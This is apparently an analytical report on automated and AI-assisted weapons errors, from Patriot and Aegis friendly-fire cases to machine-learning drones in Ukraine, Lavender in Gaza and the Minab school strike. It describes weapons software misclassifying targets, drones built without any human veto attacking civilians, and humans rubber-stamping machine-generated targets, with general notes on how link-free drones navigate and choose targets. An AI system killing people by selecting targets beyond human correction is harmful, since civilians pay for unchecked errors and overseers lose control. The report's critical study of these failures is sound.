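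In response, the Air Force immediately took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and the units launched nothing more during that war. Hawley points out that approval from a distant headquarters would often take too long to stop a ballistic missile, and that it was lucky no more of them came.

Under the Army's later, more selective rules, crews may engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode but typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, according to the manual that Brookings quotes. The Congressional Research Service described a broader change, reporting that the Army no longer uses automatic mode. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the false track as a ballistic missile, so requiring manual mode for targets the computer classifies as aircraft would have protected neither crew. The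 Army also introduced extra checks in the chain of command and training on false classifications, which address this problem better. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

### USS Gettysburg: silence from friendly aircraft

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Gettysburg used Aegis, as the Vincennes had, and was responsible for coordinating the air defence of the whole carrier group. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation a year later.

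The crew had two main ways to tell that a contact was friendly, and both were unreliable. Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., according to Air Force Times. IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists symptoms including out-of-date IFF data on the screens and replies that the system did not match to the right radar tracks. The sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working.

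This mattered because the crew would treat a missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat. Suppose a working IFF system gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply, so silence is strong evidence of a threat. If the equipment has failed and receives no replies, silence isn't evidence either way. Even a 10% chance of such a failure would reduce the factor of 50 to about 8.5. The crew didn't know about the fault, so they had no reason to allow for it.

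Other sources of information were also weaker than usual. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the missiles were fired. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Houthi forces in Yemen had responded to that evening's American air strikes sooner than expected, with drones and anti-ship missiles, and the Navy had reassigned some of the returning jets to shoot them down. This surprised the Gettysburg's captain, who raised concerns with his superiors. When the last jets approached, people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew marked two of the jets as unknown and then treated them as cruise missiles. The published accounts do not establish whether software or a person first made that identification.

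### Two missiles and almost five minutes

According to the Air Force Times reconstruction, the Gettysburg fired at the first jet at 11:25 p.m. The jet's crew watched the missile rise and assumed it was aimed at a drone. They then saw it turn towards them and ejected moments before it exploded. A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on what the ship had called a cruise missile. Someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us."

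The second missile, fired at a second jet, followed within about a minute. The jet's crew switched on their afterburners to outrun it, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The battle watch captain, who could have intervened, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

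An order given after five minutes could not have prevented either launch, though it might have protected the third jet. To save the second jet, somebody had to recognise the call, believe it and pass on an order within about a minute, or abort the missile in flight. It is unclear whether anyone tried to abort it. Fox News reported in December 2024 that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the second missile's guidance, and The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". The airmen said they saw its motor burn out and the missile explode in the water, but this does not show why it missed.

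Investigators put most of the blame on the captain. His decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), which also reports that they criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and failing to voice concerns. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), mentions a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision firmly enough. The cruiser had also had little practice with the carrier group, having spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it.

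The Vincennes investigators had been much milder on Rogers in 1988, finding that he had acted prudently. They judged him by the information he had used, while the Gettysburg's investigators judged its captain by all the information available to the ship. Rogers would probably have done badly by that standard too, since Aegis had the airliner's true altitude and civilian code. The stricter standard is more useful for preventing accidents, because a captain's belief can be reasonable given what the crew says even when someone could easily correct it by checking a screen across the room.

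The technical faults affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "across the board", and the Navy says it has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. This is a real instance of the shared flaw that Scharre describes in his argument about identical copies. The fault went unresolved through months of combat, but the crews of other ships that had it made no such mistake, or at least none that became public.

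### Fighter pilots make the same mistake

Early on 2 March 2026, in the first days of the American war with Iran, three U.S. F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen ejected safely. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that day that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). Readers could easily have taken this for another failure of an automated missile battery.

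Within two days, people familiar with the case no longer thought a surface-to-air missile was the leading explanation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. TWZ (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti pilot had fired three missiles. The damage and the survival of all six airmen suggest small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind, although this is indirect evidence. In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the Congressional Research Service counted all three aircraft as lost to friendly fire. That confirms the type of accident but not who fired, and no final findings were public by early December.

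If the reports are right, a person made three wrongful attacks in quick succession, which critics more often expect of a machine. The pilot should have been better able to check than a Patriot crew. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the normal procedure is to query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no reply, fly close enough to look. But Iranian drones were in the air that morning, and an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. It is not known whether the F-15Es were transmitting IFF codes.

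On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a U.S. F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, according to a preliminary assessment described in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at ships in the area. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reported that it was still unclear whether anything had hit the F-16. In 2003, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

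These cases show that a human decision is not a sufficient safeguard. They do not show that machines would have done better, because an automatic weapon that relied on IFF in the same airspace might have fired on the same aircraft.

### Where the corrections failed

The table separates machine faults from faults in people's decisions, and shows which chance to correct them was missed. "None known" means that no fault appears in investigators' findings or published reports.

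| Case | Machine fault | Human fault | Failed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly, but the displays made its climb hard to see. | Sailors misread the altitude and linked a military code to an airliner. | The captain approved the shot despite a warning that it might be a civilian aircraft. |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | The Phalanx locked on to chaff. | The crew left it in automatic mode near a friendly ship. | Nobody could react before the burst hit. |
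| Yugiri, 1996 | The Phalanx hit the towing aircraft instead of the target. | An officer ordered fire too early. | Nobody waited for the aircraft to leave the gun's reach. |
| South African gun, 2007 | Disputed: a sheared pin, according to the inquiry, or software. | None known. | Nobody could stop the gun in time. |
| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot classified an aircraft as a missile, and IFF failed. | The crew trusted the label. | Poor communications left the crew with no independent picture. |
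| F/A-18, 2003 | Interference created a false missile track. | A misunderstood order or an unchecked approval, depending on the account. | The standby rule failed, and nobody aborted the interceptor. |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | IFF and Link 16 were unreliable. | The captain fired on jets the crew had misidentified. | Subordinates did not object firmly, and calls to stop went unheeded. |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | None known. | A pilot reportedly fired on three friendly aircraft. | Unknown, pending final findings. |

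A person had to authorise the shot in at least three of these cases, and in others the crew could veto or abort it. More authority would not have helped the crews much, because they most often lacked a trustworthy second source of information or the time to consult it.

### Why the record gives no error rate

Readers can seldom calculate an error rate from these investigations, because most report the errors without the number of opportunities for error. Calculating how often Aegis crews fire at the wrong aircraft would also require knowing how many times they fired correctly and how many friendly aircraft they correctly left alone. The Navy has published some totals, such as the destroyer Carney's 51 engagements, but not a complete record of both.

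Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in 2003, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of these engagements were wrong. That rate is very uncertain because there were so few engagements. If each were an independent trial, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 52%.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000, and if the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, the rate per observation was below one in a million. A pilot deciding whether to fly that night would care most about the rate per sortie. A commander whose Patriot is about to fire needs the share of shots aimed at friendly aircraft, which was nearly a fifth. The rate per observation is closest to a classifier's false alarm rate, and a system can be right in almost every observation while still aiming that large a share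 of its shots at friendly aircraft.

None of these figures fairly compares people with machines. Crews tend to use automatic modes when missiles are coming in quickly and to make decisions themselves when the situation is less urgent, so people and machines face different targets. The outcomes also depend on both. When an operator approves a false classification, whether the death counts as a machine error or a human error is partly the record-keeper's choice.

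The air defence record is also biased, because it consists almost entirely of errors that people did not catch. A wrecked aircraft leads to a board of inquiry, but an operator's quiet rejection of a false track usually does not. The near misses from 1991 that Hawley heard about remained anecdotes. The nuclear false alarms have the opposite bias, since they are a record of errors that people caught. Neither record can therefore show whether overrides usually work.

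### From written rules to learned ones

Some of these failures would affect a learned classifier in the same way. If interference creates a false track, or a broken IFF system returns no reply, better classification of the same data may not recover the missing information. A learned classifier also would not have helped the tactical director in Iraq understand what the order to ready the launchers would do. The lost communications equipment and hurried training were unrelated to how programmers wrote the rules.

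A learned system that had studied many radar tracks might have distinguished a Tornado from an anti-radiation missile where the Patriot's broad criteria did not. According to Hawley, engineers spent years trying to improve target identification, including with artificial intelligence, but the equipment and crew together remained too unreliable at it. When the Patriot misidentified the Tornado, however, the British inquiry could point to the broad criteria, and the obvious repair was to narrow them. With a learned classifier, investigators might know only that the Tornado had scored highly as a missile, and retraining the classifier could introduce new errors.

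The comparison is also limited because the targets differ. Most of these weapons were built to stop missiles, which differ in speed and course from most other things in the sky. The Patriot's error rate, even if it were known precisely, would therefore not predict the error rate of a drone targeting vehicles or people on the ground.

The Patriot's testers had seen it misclassify targets, and the Gettysburg's equipment had been failing for weeks, but the operators in both cases knew too little about the fault to doubt what they saw. This is the warning that applies most directly to machine-learning weapons, because an army that retrains its classifiers every few weeks would have to tell its operators each time what the new version tends to get wrong. The Patriot's developers and trainers did not manage this even with faults that had stayed the same for years.

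## Battlefield reports: machine-learning drones that choose their own targets

Since 2024, both armies in Ukraine have reportedly tested or used small drones whose machine-learning software picks the target. These drones resemble the weapons that critics of autonomy have in mind more closely than any air defence weapon does, but the public knows very little about how well the drones work. The evidence comes from wreckage, officials and manufacturers, rather than from formal inquiries like those that followed the Patriot and Aegis accidents.

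### How a drone attacks without a radio link

A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by live video sent over a radio link, so jamming the link usually ruins the attack. A drone that flies without a link has to do the pilot's work itself.

A drone that chooses its own targets first has to find its way. Satellite navigation is easy to jam, so engineers load photographs of the terrain before launch, and the drone's computer works out its position by comparing them with the view from its camera. Ukrainian military intelligence thinks Russia's V2U attack drone navigates this way, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. Snow, smoke or fresh bomb damage could make the ground look different from the photographs.

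In the target area, a detector labels objects in the camera's pictures. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the V2U uses YOLOv5, an older version of YOLO. Newer versions lost much of their accuracy in the landmine tests. The detector runs on a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The software then needs a rule for choosing a target from the detections. A simple rule would be to attack the first object of a permitted type that scores above the threshold.

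In the final approach, the drone steers to keep the chosen object in the middle of the picture until it hits. It also has to avoid walls, trees and cables, which is a separate task from recognising the target.

The missing radio link rules out a human veto of the V2U's attacks, and the drone's speed has little to do with it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian recognition software works at an average distance of one kilometre in combat. The V2U, which cruises at 60 km/h, takes a minute to fly that far. If Russian software recognises targets at a similar distance, a person watching the video over a radio link would have most of a minute to stop the attack. A warship's crew facing a supersonic missile has much less time.

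### Drones that lock on to a pilot's target

In a much more common system, the pilot chooses the target and machine vision is used only for the last stage of the attack. Until recently, this was the only way both armies used machine vision on a large scale, according to Meduza, a Russian news site in exile.

The operator of the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, marks an object on the video, and the software tracks that part of the image by its contrast and movement. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone carries on by itself. According to CSIS, the software does not classify what it is tracking, so it cannot tell a tank from a bus. The Molniya is a semi-autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definitions. The operator can decline to mark a target, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

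Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. All the mass-produced versions have this basic guidance.

Autonomous navigation seems to make drone strikes much more likely to succeed. In its paper on Ukraine, CSIS reports that 10–20% of strikes succeed when pilots steer by hand, and 70–80% when the drone navigates autonomously. Crews can often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of the eight or nine they used to need, which fits those percentages. But the research relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

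CSIS gives no success rate for drones that choose their own targets. The 70–80% figure can't be used as one because it measures how often a drone reaches a target chosen by a person, and a drone that chooses for itself can also choose wrongly. For example, if the software chose a valid target in 80% of attacks and the drones hit whatever they chose 75% of the time, 60% of the drones would hit a valid target, 15% would hit something they should not have attacked, and 25% would miss.

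### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In August The New York Times reported that the drone's software had been choosing its final target. Meduza and The Insider, both Russian outlets in exile, summarised the evidence.

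According to Ukrainian officials and experts, the drone was a Molniya flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. It carried a Jetson Orin computer whose contents the Russians had not encrypted. The experts found terrain images on it and code that they said showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack. They said operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick out the propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building next to the station.

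The reporters could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two other drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, but denied selling the modules in Russia. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

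| Claim | Who vouches for it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Russian drones of this kind carried a Jetson Orin | Reporters who saw two wrecks, and Nvidia | The drones had enough computing power to recognise objects |
| The drone had no antenna and sent no signals | Ukrainian officials and experts | Nobody was steering it at the end |
| Its computer held terrain images | Ukrainian officials and experts | It could navigate without satellites |
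| Its code could recognise propane tanks | Ukrainian officials and experts | The software chose the final target |
| It failed to get round a building | Ukrainian officials and experts | The fatal error came in the approach |

The claim of autonomous targeting depends mostly on the code. A drone with no antenna could be flying to stored coordinates, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The Nvidia module is not decisive either. In August, Ukrainian intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, but that does not show whether the missile chooses its own targets. Ukraine could make its case much stronger by letting independent engineers examine the code.

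Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate, the drone is hard to classify. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians, but a person had chosen the petrol station. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drone would be semi-autonomous if the propane tanks there count as a "specific target group", and autonomous if the operators knew only that the station might contain something worth hitting.

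The strike is also weak evidence about whether software can tell civilians from soldiers. No account suggests that the drone mistook a person for a propane tank. People had chosen a target at a civilian site, and the drone flew badly towards it. If it had flown well, the exploding tanks might have killed more people. A radio link would have let an operator steer the drone away from the wall, but an override protects civilians only if the operator is willing to use it for that, and this operator would have belonged to the force that chose the petrol station.

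### The test near Bakhmut

In 2024, Ukraine may have attacked people with drones that chose their own targets. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, co-owner of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a 2024 test near the eastern towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians* reports that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode" and searched a set area for targets.

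The operators had no connection to the drones and received no video from them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten autonomous drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

That conclusion is uncertain. Chasiv Yar was heavily contested, and a body seen from the air some time afterwards is weak evidence of what killed the person. Gerald Mako notes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting of people and is building a battery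 of 64 interceptor drones. But he also said that the project had not progressed since the test, which he would have little reason to invent for publicity.

The result would be modest even if true. If a separate drone hit each of the two soldiers and the truck, the other seven are still unaccounted for in the published reports.

The software had to find people and vehicles, but because the instruction was to kill everything, it did not have to tell a soldier from a medic, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. Whether the attack was discriminate depended almost entirely on whether the commander was right about who was in the area. The commander may have been right that civilians had left that strip of the front, but the attack could still have killed wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the laws of war forbid attacking.

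Ukraine has since continued testing. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were trying out systems in Crimea that select targets independently. As of August 2026, Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. dev.ua reports that Ukrainian interceptors have begun to shoot down Shahed attack drones autonomously. This use of autonomy is much easier to justify than a search for soldiers, because a Shahed has nobody on board.

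### The V2U: a drone that lost its modem

Ukrainian military intelligence announced in June 2025 that Russia was using the V2U drone around Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency said the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*).

The early V2U carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network, which operators could use to take manual control, according to Militarnyi and UNITED24 Media. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered by Ukrainians in October and November 2025 had no modem or any other external link. Within about five months, the designers had removed any way for a person to correct the drone in flight. This made its guidance almost immune to jamming, since there was no signal to jam.

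In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS takes this as evidence that the drones chose their own targets and even made decisions as a group. If so, it would be a clearer case than Zaporizhzhia of software selecting civilians as targets.

However, the dates leave room for doubt about whether the May attack was autonomous. V2Us that came down in June and July 2025 still had modems, so the drones in the May attack probably had them too. An operator could have seen the crowd on video and redirected the drones. To someone on the ground, that would have looked much the same as an autonomous attack. CSIS may have further evidence from recovered software or its interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but it does not explain how it ruled out an operator.

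V2Us have been seen flying in groups of six or seven with distinctive markings on their wings. CSIS suggests that the drones may coordinate by using their cameras to recognise each other's markings, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

### Libya, 2020

An older case, from Libya in 2020, is still in dispute. Forces allied to the Tripoli government were pursuing retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that the weapons used against those fighters included the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter, and had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

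Many news reports treated this as the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone, but the panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, responded that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel described how the weapon was set up, but proving how a crew used it would require the drone's logs or a video of an attack.

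### What people could still control

The people who launch a drone with no radio cannot stop its attack. They also receive no pictures, so they would not know when to intervene.

Designers could restore part of the veto by adding a receiver for a coded abort order. A receiver does not give away the drone's position, and if the enemy jams it, the drone is no harder to control than one without a receiver. A commander could use the order to recall a second wave after learning that the first had gone wrong, or that refugees had entered the area. An operator could not use it to save a particular passer-by, because the operator would still have no video.

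Otherwise, control depends on limits set before launch. The Bakhmut drones reportedly had a search area. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a destination and, if the experts read the code correctly, a list of target types. A time limit would also restrict a drone like the V2U, which can fly for up to an hour and could stray as far as 60 km. Making it shut down after ten minutes would reduce that to 10 km.

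Some of these limits can fail together. A drone that navigates by terrain images uses the same images to check whether it is inside its permitted area. If it mistakes one village for another, it will go to the wrong place while still registering its position as within bounds. A time limit would still hold, because the clock does not depend on the camera.

The limit on target types in Zaporizhzhia excluded people as targets but did not protect people standing nearby. The designers could have made the drone climb away or disarm its warhead when something blocked its path. The most effective limit, which needed no new technology, would have been not to send the drone to a petrol station.

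### A test accident without an enemy

The cause of an accident can be unclear even in a peacetime test. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned U.S. Navy vessel out of a harbour in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

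A few weeks later, in another Navy test, one drone boat stalled and a second one ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Jeans, a Reuters reporter, quoted an anonymous source who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the vessels' systems and the separate autonomy software that controlled them. The Pentagon then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

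These accidents did not involve target recognition, so they provide little evidence about a classifier's reliability. They show that a machine can act on a wrong command before the people beside it can respond. For a vessel under tow, physically disconnecting the engine would be a better safeguard than a supervisor with a stop button. The accidents also show that little information may become public even when an accident happens in a Californian harbour, with no enemy present and the vessel still in the Navy's possession.

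### What incident collections can count

Two public collections are meant to track events like these. The AI Incident Database is a volunteer-edited list of harms involving AI. Its entry on the harbour accident, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026), dates from a year after the event and lists only DefenseScoop's news report. The entry attributes the accident to software failures and human error, an explanation that matches the Reuters story but does not appear in DefenseScoop's. The database also groups similar incidents under the first one reported, so one entry can cover several events.

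The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that works differently. Software collects news articles, then writes the summary and decides whether the event counts as an incident. The results need care:

- The V2U has at least two entries. The first, OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), followed the announcement by Ukrainian intelligence. The second, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, draws on six Ukrainian articles from one week in September 2025. Three of their headlines name the same commentator, known as Flash, so six articles do not amount to six independent sources.
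- OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026) calls the Bakhmut test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat, although Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. The entry's date is that of the disclosure, two years after the test.
- In OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the fuller reports, operators selected the station and the drone never reached it.

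These collections are useful for finding cases. Anyone who wants to know what happened has to go back to the original reports.

Those reports are a skewed sample, because the public is most likely to hear about Russian failures and Ukrainian successes. Ukraine has good reason to publicise Russian drones that kill civilians, while Russia has good reason to stay silent about them. Ukrainian manufacturers like to talk about their successes, but neither they nor the army gain from describing a drone that turned on its own side. Even specialists can miss a great deal. CSIS interviewed dozens of people for its paper on Ukraine and concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. The paper covers events up to at least December 2024, and if Kokhanovskyy is right, the Bakhmut test had already taken place.

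Wreckage can reveal some of what is kept secret. Mako warns that drones without a link may leave no operator logs or video for investigators, but the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia apparently preserved both the map and the target list. Investigators cannot count on finding readable data, because Ukraine encrypts the software on its own drones to stop Russia from copying it, and that would also prevent anyone examining a wrongful attack from reading it.

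As with the air defence accidents, these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they omit the total number of attacks. A drone that destroys an empty truck behind Russian lines will rarely make the news, but one that kills three people at a petrol station will, so failures are bound to be overrepresented among published cases. Even so, the published cases probably don't include every failure.

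Armies may not know what their drones hit, even though they know how many they launched. A drone with no link to an operator sends back no record, which is why the Ukrainians had to send piloted drones to look for bodies near Bakhmut. Unless someone makes that check after every attack, the army will not know how often the weapon kills the wrong people.

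## Battlefield reports: people approving targets and intelligence produced with AI

Israel's Lavender system, the American Maven Smart System and the chatbot behind a false report about a Chinese ship are decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Critics of drones that choose their own targets usually want a person to approve each attack. A person did so with these systems, so their use shows what human approval does in practice.

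### Lavender: approval in twenty seconds

Lavender is Israeli army software that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The main account comes from +972 Magazine (2024), whose reporter Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored nearly every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and the army chose the score above which a person became a target. +972 Magazine reports that in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes. One officer said the total kept changing because it depended on where the army set the cutoff score.

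Officers who approved these targets did not have to examine the intelligence behind a name or find out why the software had chosen it. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one source said the human role was often that of a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

The sources said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Intelligence staff got that figure by checking several hundred of the marked people by hand. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not militants by the army's own standards. The true number could be higher, because the staff presumably relied on much of the same intelligence as the software.

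Checking that a target is male catches only some of these errors. Suppose ten of every 100 marked people were marked by mistake. If five of the ten are women, the check removes them and leaves five errors among 95 approved targets. But it would not catch mistakes the sources described, such as marking a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone.

A warship's crew has little time because a missile is approaching, but these officers had only twenty seconds per name because there were many names and few people to check them. At that rate, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Fifty officers working 40-hour weeks could have spent twenty minutes on each name and finished in just over six weeks. Some suspects would have moved in the meantime, but the army could have checked their identities before locating them.

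The Israeli army denied the central claims. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The rules may well have required this, but the officers were describing what people did. The six anonymous officers may not have been typical, although several admitted to conduct that reflected badly on them. The army could settle much of the dispute by publishing how long each approval took and how many targets officers rejected.

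### Minab: a school in an old target record

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The American target record still described it as military.

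*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and flagged it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Officers at Central Command took the coordinates for the strike from this outdated data, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Futurism.

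Senior commanders had one more chance to catch the mistake, because some of the databases carried warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, CNN reported in July. The commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway. Two sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said they did so for "expediency". The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it.

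### What Maven did

Maven, built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that staff can use it to plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets, rank them and match them with weapons. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. A public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had drawn attention to Claude shortly before the school strike.

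The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help. The targets they struck may not have been the ones Claude suggested. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, on average. The pace then slowed. According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

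No public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target. Albergotti's sources thought the base had probably been on a list Central Command had compiled over decades, and said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part.

Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are too old to show much about the 2026 software. They also don't explain the mistake in Minab, which was about who was using the building. A perfect classifier could have correctly identified it as a building without correcting that mistake.

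### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April the local Iranian prosecutor gave a total of 156, down from 168. That total included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. Earlier reports gave higher figures, with Lawfare reporting at least 175 deaths and CNN citing Iranian state media reports of 168 children and 14 adults killed, a total of 182.

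The lower figures are probably more accurate, because they come from later attempts to identify each victim. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% of the bodies were at first unidentifiable, which would have made early counts unreliable. The prosecutor also had no obvious reason to understate the total. Boys had classes on the ground floor of Shajareh Tayyebeh, which many reports describe as a girls' school, and 73 of the 120 pupils in the prosecutor's count were boys.

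### Human error or too much speed

Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and studied the satellite photographs. They missed a new wall and a separate entrance, although even Iranian business listings showed that the school existed. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since an internet search might have revealed the school. That is plausible, but somebody would have had to tell the software to search. Officials told The New York Times that the strike was "human error" regardless of what the investigation found about AI. Lawfare compares the strike with mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and 10 civilians in 2021. Those strikes did not lead to similar speculation about AI.

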